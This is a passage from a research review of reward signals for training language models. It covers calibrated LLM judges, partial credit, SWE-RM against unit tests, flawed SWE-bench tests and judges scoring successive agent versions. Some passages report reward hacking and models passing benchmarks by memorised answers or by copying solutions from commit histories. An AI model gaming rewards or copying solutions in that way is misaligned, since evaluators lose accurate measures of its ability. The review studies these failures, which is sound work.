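A Platt fit then corrects the average. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted its two parameters on 1,024 labelled answers to competition problems from the public MATH dataset. Four other models wrote the answers, so none came from the policy to be trained. The fit gave a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, which turns a raw score of 0.90 into 0.85 and a raw score of 0.50 into 0.36. They froze both parameters throughout training.

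### Four rewards in the same training run

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 5,584 MATH problems for 100 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. Only the reward differed between runs. One run used a *softmax judge*, which has the same Qwen3.8-27B backbone, prompt, averaging and calibration procedure, but reads the probabilities that the ordinary language model gives to the option letters. Another used a coin flip as the reward. MATH500 is a set of 500 held-out problems.

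| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average answer length on MATH500 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 72.2 | 11.3 | 837 |
| Random | 72.8 | 12.3 | 863 |
| Softmax judge | 75.5 | 12.9 | 856 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8 | 16.5 | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 14.4 | 1,049 |

The experiment includes a random reward as a control because earlier work found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the reward carries no information. The random run gained only 0.65 points, which is within the noise, while the run with the judge gained 4.65. Neither the optimizer nor the extra practice on MATH problems can therefore explain most of the judge run's improvement.

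The answer key's result shows how the judge's gain of 4.65 points compares with what this recipe can deliver when answers are checked against a reference. The key's gain was 4.75 points. The 95% interval for the difference between the two policies (judge minus key) runs from −1.75 to +1.50 points, so the judge may have lost more than a third of the key's gain, or none of it. Agnihotri and Kapoor call the key a ceiling, which is slightly too strong because programs that check answers against a key also reject some correct ones.

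The two best policies learned to write longer answers, while the other two policies' answers stayed about the same length. This increase doesn't require a judge that favors long answers, because it also occurred with the answer key, which has no such bias.

### Calibration on the policy's own answers

In every run, the training code recorded whether each rollout's answer matched the answer key, but used this result as a reward only in runs designed to do so. Agnihotri and Kapoor could therefore check each judge on all 25,600 rollouts of its own run, as the policy changed.

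| On the policy's own rollouts | Calibrated judge | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

The last row tests for reward hacking. A policy that had learned to fool its judge would push the average reward above the true accuracy, and neither policy did. But the test was short, with only slightly more rollouts in the whole run than in three of the 8,192-rollout batches Huang and colleagues used. The collapse they saw with their fine-tuned judge came after hundreds of steps.

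Halving the calibration error did not produce a clearly better policy. The policy trained with the better-calibrated judge scored 1.30 points higher on MATH500 than the one trained with the softmax judge, with an interval from −0.50 to +3.10. Evaluating one checkpoint twice gave scores that differed by almost a point, so a lead of this size from single runs is weak evidence of a better policy.

Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this result to the 57% of groups in which all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. Every answer in such a group deserves the same reward, so a better judge can add almost nothing. In the mixed groups, the calibrated judge ranked answers better. When only one answer in eight was correct, it gave that answer the highest score 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the softmax judge and 12.5% for guessing.

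Another reason is probably that GRPO ignores any constant added to a whole group's rewards. A judge that scored every answer 0.1 too low would have an ECE of about 0.1 but train exactly the same policy as one without that error. Some of the softmax judge's calibration error is this kind of constant offset. The two judges differ much less in AUROC, which measures ranking, than in ECE.

### Where the probabilities fail

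For a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor kept only the 1,758 training problems that the base model had solved in at most three of eight attempts. During training on these problems, the judge assigned answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct.

The base rate explains at least part of this. In the calibration set, 36% of the answers were correct. If only the base rate had changed, correcting the scores by Bayes' rule would mean subtracting about 1.0 from the logit of each one, so an answer scored 0.50 would have a 0.27 chance of being correct. The same reasoning fits the judge's slight underconfidence on the full training set, where probably more answers were correct than in the calibration set.

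Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the two parameters on about a hundred labelled hard answers. That should fix the average, but it might not help the policy. They used Dr. GRPO, in which the size of the gap between two rewards matters, and a refit can shrink that gap. For example, subtracting 1.0 from the logits turns scores of 0.65 and 0.20 into 0.41 and 0.08, which reduces the gap from 0.45 to 0.32. A refit also can't improve the ranking, and the AUROC on these problems was only 0.89. With a cutoff of 0.5, the judge accepted 65% of the correct answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. Wrong answers were so common that they made up about four in ten of the answers it accepted.

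The judge was also overconfident on code and graduate-level science. In tests without any training, answers with a raw score above 0.9 were correct 74% of the time in code and 76% in science, although only 49 science answers scored that high. The corresponding figures were 87% in mathematics, 91% in instruction following and 94% in a broad test of knowledge. A judge that reads a program without running it can easily miss the unusual input on which the program fails. Refitting the calibration on 100 labelled code answers reduced the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090, but this doesn't improve the judge's ability to find errors in code.

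### Partial credit when every answer is wrong

The base model failed all eight attempts on 823 of the training problems. An answer key scores all eight as zero, so the policy learns nothing from them. A judge can still distinguish an attempt that went wrong near the end from one that was wrong from the start.

To get this signal, Agnihotri and Kapoor split a response into n steps and ask the judge which step contains the first error, with "no error" as one of the options. The judge returns a probability q for each option, and the response's progress is the expected share of steps before the first error:

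progress = q(no error) + Σ q(step k) × (k − 1)/n

Suppose the judge gives a five-step answer a probability of 0.1 for "no error", 0.3 for a first error at step 2 and 0.6 for a first error at step 4. The answer's progress is 0.1 + 0.3 × 1/5 + 0.6 × 3/5 = 0.52. Another answer gets 0.1 for "no error" and 0.9 for step 1, so its progress is 0.1. In the version that combines both sources, an answer that the key accepts gets a reward of 1, and any other answer gets half its progress. Both answers here are wrong, so their rewards are 0.26 and 0.05, and GRPO makes the first more likely than the second.

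This only makes sense if the judge finds the real errors. To check, the researchers took 800 failed answers and had the base model finish each one four times from just before the step the judge flagged and four times from just after it. The model reached the correct answer in 13.3% of attempts without the flagged step and in 6.9% with it. Including a randomly chosen step instead made no difference.

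| Reward on the hard problems (50 steps) | MATH500 | Hardest level of MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 72.2 | 44.8 |
| Judge alone, with partial credit | 74.1 | 48.9 |
| Answer key | 75.3 | 50.6 |
| Answer key, with partial credit from the judge | 75.7 | 52.1 |

The judge alone still improved the policy by 1.9 points (interval 0.2 to 3.8). None of the differences from the answer key is significant, so the evidence for partial credit is promising but inconclusive.

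Partial credit may have held back the run without a key. In that run, correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, whereas the key would have given them 1 and 0. The judge's average probability of 0.28 implies that only about half of the 0.41 came from doubt that the answer was wrong. The rest was partial credit, which narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers. Adding the key avoids most of this problem, because a wrong answer can then earn at most 0.5 and a correct one always earns 1.

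### How far the result carries

These results come from one training run per reward and one policy with 1.7 billion parameters. The intervals reflect variation between test problems, not between random seeds. The researchers built the judge they tested, but they fixed their hypotheses before the training runs, released the judge and reported comparisons that it lost. For example, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs beat it on two benchmarks of such pairs, though the researchers never trained a policy with that model.

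A more serious limitation is that the judge is about fifteen times the size of the policy and may be able to produce the answers itself. MATH has been public since 2021, and a model of this size can solve many of its problems. The softmax judge has the same backbone and so probably the same ability, which leaves no control that separates checking a solution from recalling the answer. Agnihotri and Kapoor conclude that an equally good training signal is available for problems that have no reference answer. Their experiments don't establish this, because every problem had a key, and on the hard problems the judge was overconfident and seemed to train a slightly worse policy than the key did. The experiments do support the narrower but still useful conclusion that a large model can replace the key in training a much smaller one on material the large model already handles well.

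### Right answers by invalid reasoning

The judge is asked only about the final answer, and "true accuracy" in these comparisons is measured against the answer key, so neither takes account of the reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. This invalid step yields the correct answer, 1/4, so it would get full marks under an answer key.

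Their annotators sorted 131 such faults in a small model's correct answers into six types. The most common was using an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. The most troubling were "miracle steps", where the correct result appears after a derivation that doesn't lead to it. When the researchers made the model answer the problems with miracle steps without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other faults. They suspect the model had memorized answers, though they acknowledge that this evidence is only a correlation.

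Estimates of how often this happens depend on how strictly the solutions are judged. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 experts, all former olympiad contestants or finalists in national selection, grade full solutions whose final answers were correct. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini-2.5-Pro lost about 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%, although the two had started with similar accuracy. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used an LLM judge to look for invalid steps and found them in 20% to 40% of correct rollouts from three models, including Qwen3-1.7B, the policy that Agnihotri and Kapoor trained. In *ContextRL* (2026), which trains models on problems with images, the share works out to about 15% of answers that matched the key.

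It's unclear whether training with an answer key makes flawed reasoning behind correct answers more or less common. Ding and colleagues found that the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30% while accuracy rose. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that in a larger model, the share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose steadily from the first steps, though many still had flawed reasoning. Both findings could be true of different problems. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identifies a group of hard problems on which the reasoning behind correct answers stayed poor throughout training.

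Punishing flawed solutions from the start is risky because, early in training, they may be the only ones that reach the correct answer. Ding and colleagues give a reward of 1 to a sound solution with a correct answer, 0 to a flawed solution with a correct answer, and −1 to a wrong answer. In a group with one flawed solution and seven wrong answers, the mean reward is −0.875, so the flawed solution still gets a positive advantage. In a group with five sound solutions, one flawed solution and two wrong answers, the mean is 0.375, so the flawed solution's advantage is negative. Policies trained this way did better on AIME and graduate-level science than policies trained on the answer key alone.

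Mang and colleagues replaced the answer key with a model that scores the whole solution against a rubric for each problem. The share of AIME 2024 problems that the policy solved soundly at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the reward model and judged which solutions were sound, so some of this gain may be closer agreement with Gemini. But a human check found no bias toward the new policy, and the gain is large.

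Both methods need a judge that can read a proof, and a correct conclusion seems to make judges lenient. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a student's solution found the right final area but left out required steps. Experts gave it 9 of 14 points, while Gemini called it completely correct. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), an expert gave 0.5 to a proof that lacked a necessary assumption about a graph, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 0.9.

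Newer judges are better, but not uniformly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) compares the scores that three of them gave to solutions from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad with the scores after human review:

| Proofs written by | After human review | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
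| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

All three judges look excellent when nearly every proof is right, but on the weakest set, two of them graded proofs 12 and 19 points too high. This matters for training because a policy produces weak proofs while it is still learning. GPT-5.4's near-perfect record covers only six problems, and the human reviewers started from automated grades, which may have influenced them. On research-level mathematics, experts in *LemmaBench* (2026) reviewed 44 proofs that an LLM judge had accepted and confirmed between 67% and 83% of them, depending on the model that wrote them.

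A known final answer can make the judge's task easier. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) first compare the final answer with the key, then have GPT-OSS-120B check that every step follows from something already established. This filter was right on 93.5% of 200 solutions. The researchers compared its verdicts with GPT-5.4's and settled only the disagreements by hand, so the figure doesn't account for flaws that both models missed.

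## Software repair: unit tests and a learned reward model

Because code can be run, the reward in software repair usually comes from unit tests, which are small programs that call the code and check the results. Shum and colleagues trained policies with rewards from such tests, from a reward model that never runs the code, and from both together. The combination did best, although the reward model had learned what counts as success from the same kind of tests.

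### Running the patch or reading the attempt

SWE-bench contains tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue, usually a bug report, that the project's developers have since resolved. The policy gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two kinds of test used for grading. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The others already pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to catch patches that break something else. The policy sees none of these tests, and its patch has to pass all of them. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks, chosen after three experts had reviewed each candidate for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

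In training, a patch that passes the unit tests gets a reward of 1 and any other patch gets 0. An attempt can involve a hundred rounds of reading files, running commands and editing code, but it receives only this single reward. A failed attempt that was one line away from a correct fix gets the same 0 as any other failed attempt.

The reward model instead uses the record of an attempt to estimate the probability that it succeeded, so it can rank one failed attempt above another and needs no environment to run the code. However, these records can be too long for the model's context window. With a window of 32,000 tokens, a reward model could score only 12.5% of the attempts that Shum and colleagues collected, compared with 99.5% with a window of 128,000. Their final model, SWE-RM, has a window of 256,000 tokens.

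### Why picking the best attempt isn't enough

A common way to evaluate this kind of reward model is to have a policy attempt each task many times (here 32), keep the highest-scoring attempt, and count how often it passes the tests. By this measure, two early versions of the reward model were almost equally good, with version A raising the share of solved tasks by 4.7 points and version B by 4.5. But when they were used as training rewards, the policy trained with A improved smoothly, while the one trained with B became unstable and collapsed.

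Other measurements did reveal a difference. The AUROC of A was 0.095 higher, and its expected calibration error was about a third of B's. (One sentence in the paper swaps the names and blames A for the misleading rewards, but the figures and the surrounding text show that it means B.)

An invented example shows how two reward models can pick equally well and still teach different things. Suppose a policy makes four attempts at a task, two of them correct:

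| Attempt | Score from model 1 | Advantage | Score from model 2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.27 |
| Correct | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.3 | −1.50 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.7 | +0.35 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.6 | −0.12 |

Both models give their highest score to a correct attempt, so they do equally well at selection, which uses only the top-scoring attempt. Training uses all four scores, and training with model 2 makes the policy less likely to repeat one of its correct solutions and more likely to repeat a wrong one.

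Among the versions of the reward model that Shum and colleagues trained on different ratios of successful to failed attempts, the best at selection was again not the best calibrated. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, a large coding model, the version trained on four failures per success was the best at selection, with 71.8% of tasks solved, but its calibration error was 0.299. The version trained on two successes per failure reached 71.0% with an error of 0.121.

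Shum and colleagues conclude that a reward for training has to separate right from wrong across all attempts and be well calibrated. Their case for separation is convincing, but calibration is less well supported. In an appendix, they argue that a perfectly calibrated reward produces the same average update as the true labels. This can't be true in general, since a reward that always equals the base rate is perfectly calibrated but gives the policy nothing to learn from. Some calibration errors are also harmless here, because their training algorithm, GSPO, computes advantages as GRPO does, so adding a constant to every score has no effect.

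The AUROC figure can also mislead because it pools 16,000 attempts at 500 tasks. A reward model that could only tell easy tasks from hard ones would do better than chance, yet it would be useless in training, which compares attempts at the same task. An AUROC computed within each task would be a better guide. There is some within-task evidence for A and B. On eight randomly chosen tasks with 32 attempts each, A consistently scored successful attempts higher, while B's scores for successes and failures overlapped.

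It's also unclear why B was worse. Both versions learned from 20,000 attempts, but A's came from several models and datasets, while B's came from Claude Sonnet 4 and a single dataset. The policy being trained was a Qwen model, so its attempts may have been too different from the ones B learned from.

### Adding the two rewards together

For the main experiment, Shum and colleagues added the reward model's score s, which lies between 0 and 1, to a reward based on the tests:

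- 1 + s if the patch passes the tests
- −0.5 + s if the policy never finished the attempt
- s in all other cases

A passing patch that the reward model scores at 0.1 gets 1.1, while a failing patch that it scores at 0.9 gets only 0.9. The reward model can therefore never lift a finished failure above a success. What it does is rank the successes among themselves and the failures among themselves. (This is only one of several ways to combine two sources.)

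The score matters most when all the attempts at a task fail, because the policy would then learn nothing from tests alone. This helps if the tests are faulty and reject correct patches, since the reward model may still score the best ones higher. But the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, which can turn a negligible difference in scores into a full-sized update. Failures with scores between 0.02 and 0.06 can push the policy just as hard as failures with scores between 0.1 and 0.5.

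The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had first been fine-tuned on recorded attempts by coding agents. It made 16 attempts at each task. After training with the combined reward it solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% after training with tests alone. With the reward model alone, the policy improved faster at first but ended up weaker than with the combination. The same policies also took four other benchmarks:

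| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The three-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is 15 tasks out of 500, with one attempt at each, so it could well be chance. The combination also leads tests alone on the other four benchmarks, by 1.5 to 2.5 points. That makes it more likely that this policy is better, but a second training run might not give the same result.

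The last row shows a much larger effect, but it comes from a third reward model, not from version B. Besides being poorly calibrated, that model had a lower AUROC and was trained on only 5,000 attempts, all by Claude Sonnet 4, whereas SWE-RM was trained on about 100,000. The row shows that a bad reward model can do serious damage even when its selection accuracy looks comparable, but it doesn't isolate calibration as the cause.

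### Two sources that learned from the same tests

The unit tests and the SWE-RM score are not independent signals of a patch's quality, because SWE-RM learned to answer YES or NO from labels produced by running fail-to-pass tests. A score of 0.8 therefore means, at best, an 80% chance that the patch passes such tests, which is not quite the same as an 80% chance that it is correct.

The reward model can avoid some of the mistakes in its labels. Suppose the tests for one task reject a good patch because of an unusual function name. The reward model doesn't take those tests as input, and it has learned from many other tasks what a successful repair looks like, so it may still give the patch a high score. Shum and colleagues also removed tasks on which no attempt succeeded, because overly strict tests often cause these failures.

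Mistakes shared by many test suites are more dangerous than isolated ones. If tests in most projects miss a certain kind of bug, patches with that bug will be labelled YES throughout the training data, and the reward model will learn to accept them. The tests and the reward model will then accept the same faulty patches, so their agreement is no evidence that a patch works. Filtering out tasks without successes doesn't help, because the problem is faulty patches being counted as successes.

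The evaluation can't reveal errors that the tests and the reward model share either, because AUROC, calibration error and the benchmark scores all count a patch as correct if it passes the tests. To find out how often both are wrong together, someone would have to review patches that both accept.

### A judge that predicts the tests

If running code takes too much time or compute, one alternative is to show a language model the code and the tests and ask what would happen. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tried this on single functions rather than whole patches. A model split the reference solutions to programming exercises into functions and wrote tests for each function. A small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, then wrote its own versions of the functions. To label each version, the researchers inserted it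 into the reference program, left everything else unchanged and ran the tests. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, was given the function and its tests and predicted whether the function would pass them all.

This comparison is unusually clear because running the tests settles whether a function passes them. When the judge disagrees with the tests, the judge is wrong. On a sample of 88,469 functions, the judge correctly rejected 94.1% of those that failed but accepted only 52.2% of those that passed.

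The overall agreement rate of 73.2% hides this and also overstates agreement on the training data. It is the midpoint between the two figures, so the sample contained about equal numbers of passing and failing functions. In the training data, passing functions were about 2.5 times as common as failing ones. If the judge's error rates stay the same there, agreement drops to about 64%, and more than half of the functions the judge marks as failing actually pass.

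One possible reason for the harshness is that a function has to pass every test, and most functions had five or six. If the judge wrongly predicted failure on 11% of individual tests, and these mistakes were independent, it would reject about 48% of working functions. So a judge could be fairly good at predicting single tests and still do badly on the full set. The calibrated judge that Agnihotri and Kapoor tested on code was given no tests and had the opposite fault, being too confident that programs were correct. Whether a judge is too harsh or too lenient seems to depend on what it has to decide.

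Nechnech and colleagues then trained the small coding model with each set of labels. The model learned from a fixed collection of programs marked as good or bad and did not generate new ones during training, so this was not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. All three training runs used labels for whether the whole program passed its tests, and two also used labels for individual functions.

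| Labels | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 86.0 | 74.1 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Whole program only | 87.8 | 74.1 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Program, plus functions labelled by execution | 87.8 | 74.6 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Program, plus functions labelled by the judge | 86.0 | 74.6 | 9.5 | 11.2 |

On three of these four benchmarks, the judge's labels were worse than no function labels. Nechnech and colleagues report a 25.8% drop relative to execution labels on BigCodeBench Hard, but the benchmark has only 148 problems, so the drop is from 19 solved problems to 14. The advantage of execution labels over whole-program labels held across three random seeds, whereas the result for the judge's labels comes from one run. The direction of the effect is believable because the judge rejected so many correct functions, but its size is uncertain.

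Execution labels depend on the tests, so Nechnech and colleagues checked the tests by introducing small faults into correct functions, such as changing a "less than" to a "greater than". The tests caught 92.6% of these faults. They also replaced only the functions labelled as faulty in failing programs with the reference versions. This repaired 74.9% of the programs, compared with 32.9% when they replaced randomly chosen functions and 1.2% when they replaced functions labelled as correct.

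The labels therefore mostly point to real faults, but some are wrong. One exercise was to decide whether a pile of shoes can be sorted into pairs. The only surviving test for the main function used an empty pile, so a function that failed on non-empty piles still counted as correct. The function tests also found faults that the original whole-program tests had missed. For example, a task-scheduling program passed its whole-program tests even though one function gave too small an answer when there were many tasks.

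### Tests, a judge and people on the same code

The experiments above use tests as the standard. *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses human review. Each of its 28 tasks is based on the published code of a language-modelling paper with a function removed, which the model has to write from the paper's description. Each task has around three test cases. An LLM judge compares the new function with the original and classifies it as completely correct, correct in logic but badly implemented, or wrong in logic. Human reviewers used the same three categories.

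| System | Passes the tests | Judge: completely correct | People: completely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 17.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.9% | 7.1% | 32.1% |
| o4-mini | 42.9% | 25.0% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o as an agent | 25.0% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4.1 as an agent | 32.1% | 17.9% | 32.1% |
| o4-mini as an agent | 35.7% | 35.7% | 39.3% |

The judge was again the strictest source. On average it accepted 18% of the functions, while people accepted 31% and the tests 36%. The choice of source can also reverse a ranking. GPT-4.1 passed the tests on 12 tasks when it simply answered a prompt and on 9 when it worked as an agent that could explore the code. The judge favored the agent, 5 to 2, and people rated the two equally. These counts are small, but a developer would have used them to choose between the two setups.

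According to Yan and colleagues, the judge chose the same category as the human reviewers in 62.5% of cases, while 9.5% were direct conflicts. Later in the same discussion, they put the agreement above 70% without explaining the difference. With three categories and this mix of verdicts, the judge and the people would agree about 39% of the time by chance, so 62.5% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.38. That is far below the kappa of 0.93 that Huang and colleagues found between GPT-4o and people on mathematical answers. Comparing two short answers is much easier than comparing two implementations of an algorithm.

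In nearly all the conflicts, people accepted a function that the judge rejected. Yan and colleagues think the judge paid too much attention to whether the code resembled the original, and so rejected correct solutions that worked differently. But they also found that reviewers tended to accept unfamiliar, plausible code even when its output was wrong, so the human verdicts are an imperfect standard too. Their conclusion that tests and a judge together approximate human judgment well is hard to reconcile with the judge accepting 2 functions as correct where people accepted 9.

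### When tests reject correct patches

In the most thorough check of the tests, OpenAI audited the 138 of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. One task was to make the Python tool pylint include type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the issue, so the tests crash on a correct patch that uses any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the issue. For example, the developers of sympy, a mathematics library, had fixed three issues together, and the tests cover all three although the task describes only one.

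The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which were the ones most likely to be flawed. If none of the other 362 tasks were flawed, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16%. Both figures are shares of tasks, not false-reject rates, since a flawed test may still accept many correct patches.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Software agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of them as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers confirmed 249 (34.1%), hence the estimate of about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. A lower share makes sense because a broken task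 can still be solvable, and some of the tasks OpenAI counted have tests that are too easy to pass.

In training, an impossible task mostly wastes computing time, because every attempt gets the same reward. A task that the policy can pass only by guessing a hidden detail is worse, because training then rewards the guess. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks rated almost impossible in the audit. In one of them, a Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Training on tasks like this would reward a policy for the same kind of recall.

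Scores on SWE-bench Pro suggest that this isn't rare. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Excluding tasks whose main flaw was weak tests, about 23% to 25% of the benchmark had tests or instructions that should make an honest solution fail, so the highest honest pass rate should be about 75% to 77%. The best model scored above that, so it must have passed some of those tasks by luck, good guesses or memory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

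### When tests accept patches that maintainers reject

Both of OpenAI's audits were better suited to finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient. The audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed. The automated filter for SWE-bench Pro examined the tests and the attempts, but a bad patch that passes leaves no error message to investigate. The engineers named weak tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents, so weak tests also seem easy to miss.

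METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) looks at patches that pass the tests. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes go into a project. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the tests.

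Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided all the acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were as acceptable as the human ones would score 100%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Averaged over the five models, the test pass rate was 24 points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

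Only some of these rejections are false accepts by the tests. Maintainers turned down some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which unit tests aren't meant to check. Other patches broke unrelated code or didn't fix the issue, which the tests should have caught. Even when METR counted every patch that the maintainer thought was at least 80% of the way to being merged, the success rates were only about half of those from the tests, so finishing touches don't explain the whole gap. Unlike in normal review, the maintainers couldn't run the usual automated checks, and the models couldn't respond to feedback as a human contributor would. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better.

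METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, but 27 issues are too few to tell, since the true rate could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 19%. The samples also differed. METR's patches came from only three projects, while OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, where unfair tests are more likely.

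The maintainers' rejections point to qualities that neither reward source in the SWE-RM experiment rewards, such as readable code and adherence to a project's conventions. A policy trained on tests gets no reward for either. A reward model reads the patch and could in principle judge both, but SWE-RM learned from labels that don't reflect them. Labels from maintainers would be the obvious alternative, but they would be slow to collect and noisy, given that the maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had already merged.

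## One fixed judge, successive versions of an agent

An error rate is measured on a particular set of rollouts. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated their judge on other models' answers before training began, and Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM on recorded attempts by existing coding agents. Both reward sources then scored a policy that had not produced any of that data. Developers do the same when they score two versions of a finished agent with one judge and release the higher-scoring one. If the judge makes different mistakes on the two versions, the higher score can mislead even though the judge hasn't changed. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured how often this happens with coding agents.

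### How changing error rates distort a comparison

Suppose an agent solves a share p of its tasks. A judge with false-accept rate F and Youden index J accepts a share F of the wrong rollouts and F + J of the correct ones, so its overall acceptance rate is

a = F + J × p

If the judge kept the old version's error rates, it would accept a share F_old + J_old × p_new of the new version's rollouts. The *differential error*, δ, is the gap between the actual acceptance rate and this figure:

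δ = a_new − (F_old + J_old × p_new)

Subtracting the old version's acceptance rate, a_old = F_old + J_old × p_old, from the new one gives the central result:

judged difference = δ + J_old × true difference

If the error rates stay the same, δ is zero and the judge shrinks the difference but preserves its sign. For example, an index of 0.6 turns a true gain of 3 points into a judged gain of 1.8. A differential error can bias the judged difference in either direction, and it matters most when the true difference between two versions is small.

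The *Rogan-Gladen correction* is meant to undo the shrinkage. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. It solves the first equation for p:

estimated p = (a − F) / J

The hypothetical judge from the first section, with a false-accept rate of 5% and an index of 0.90, accepted 14% of the answers to the harder problems. The correction gives (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.10, the true share of correct answers.

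F and J have to come from labelled rollouts, and reusing the old version's values for the new version avoids more labelling. The new version's acceptance rate is δ + F_old + J_old × p_new, so the corrected estimate is p_new + δ / J_old. This removes the shrinkage but enlarges the differential error, because J_old is below 1.

In the following invented example, the judge accepts more of the new version's failures and is otherwise the same:

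| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 60% | 63% |
| Recall of the judge | 80% | 80% |
| False-accept rate of the judge | 20% | 30.8% |
| Rollouts accepted | 56% | 61.8% |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 60% | 69.7% |

The old index is 0.6, the true gain is 3 points, and δ is 4 points. The judge reports a gain of 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8 points, which is 2.8 too many. Dividing by the old index gives a corrected gain of 9.7 points, which is 6.7 too many. With the same δ, the correction would help only if the new version were more than about 27 points better or 7 points worse, because only then would removing the shrinkage outweigh enlarging the differential error.

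### Thirty-five coding agents and three judges

Li used 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all made with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that lets a language model work on a repository through shell commands. The submissions differ in the language model, its settings or the release of mini-SWE-agent. The judges saw the repository name, the issue and the patch, but not the tests, and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. On the 250 issues in the study, the agents' pass rates ranged from 20.0% to 77.6%.

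The table compares the judges' verdicts with the test results on 8,743 patches. The medians are over the 35 agents. The last two columns give the average size of each judge's error, in percentage points, when it compares an old version of an agent with a new one.

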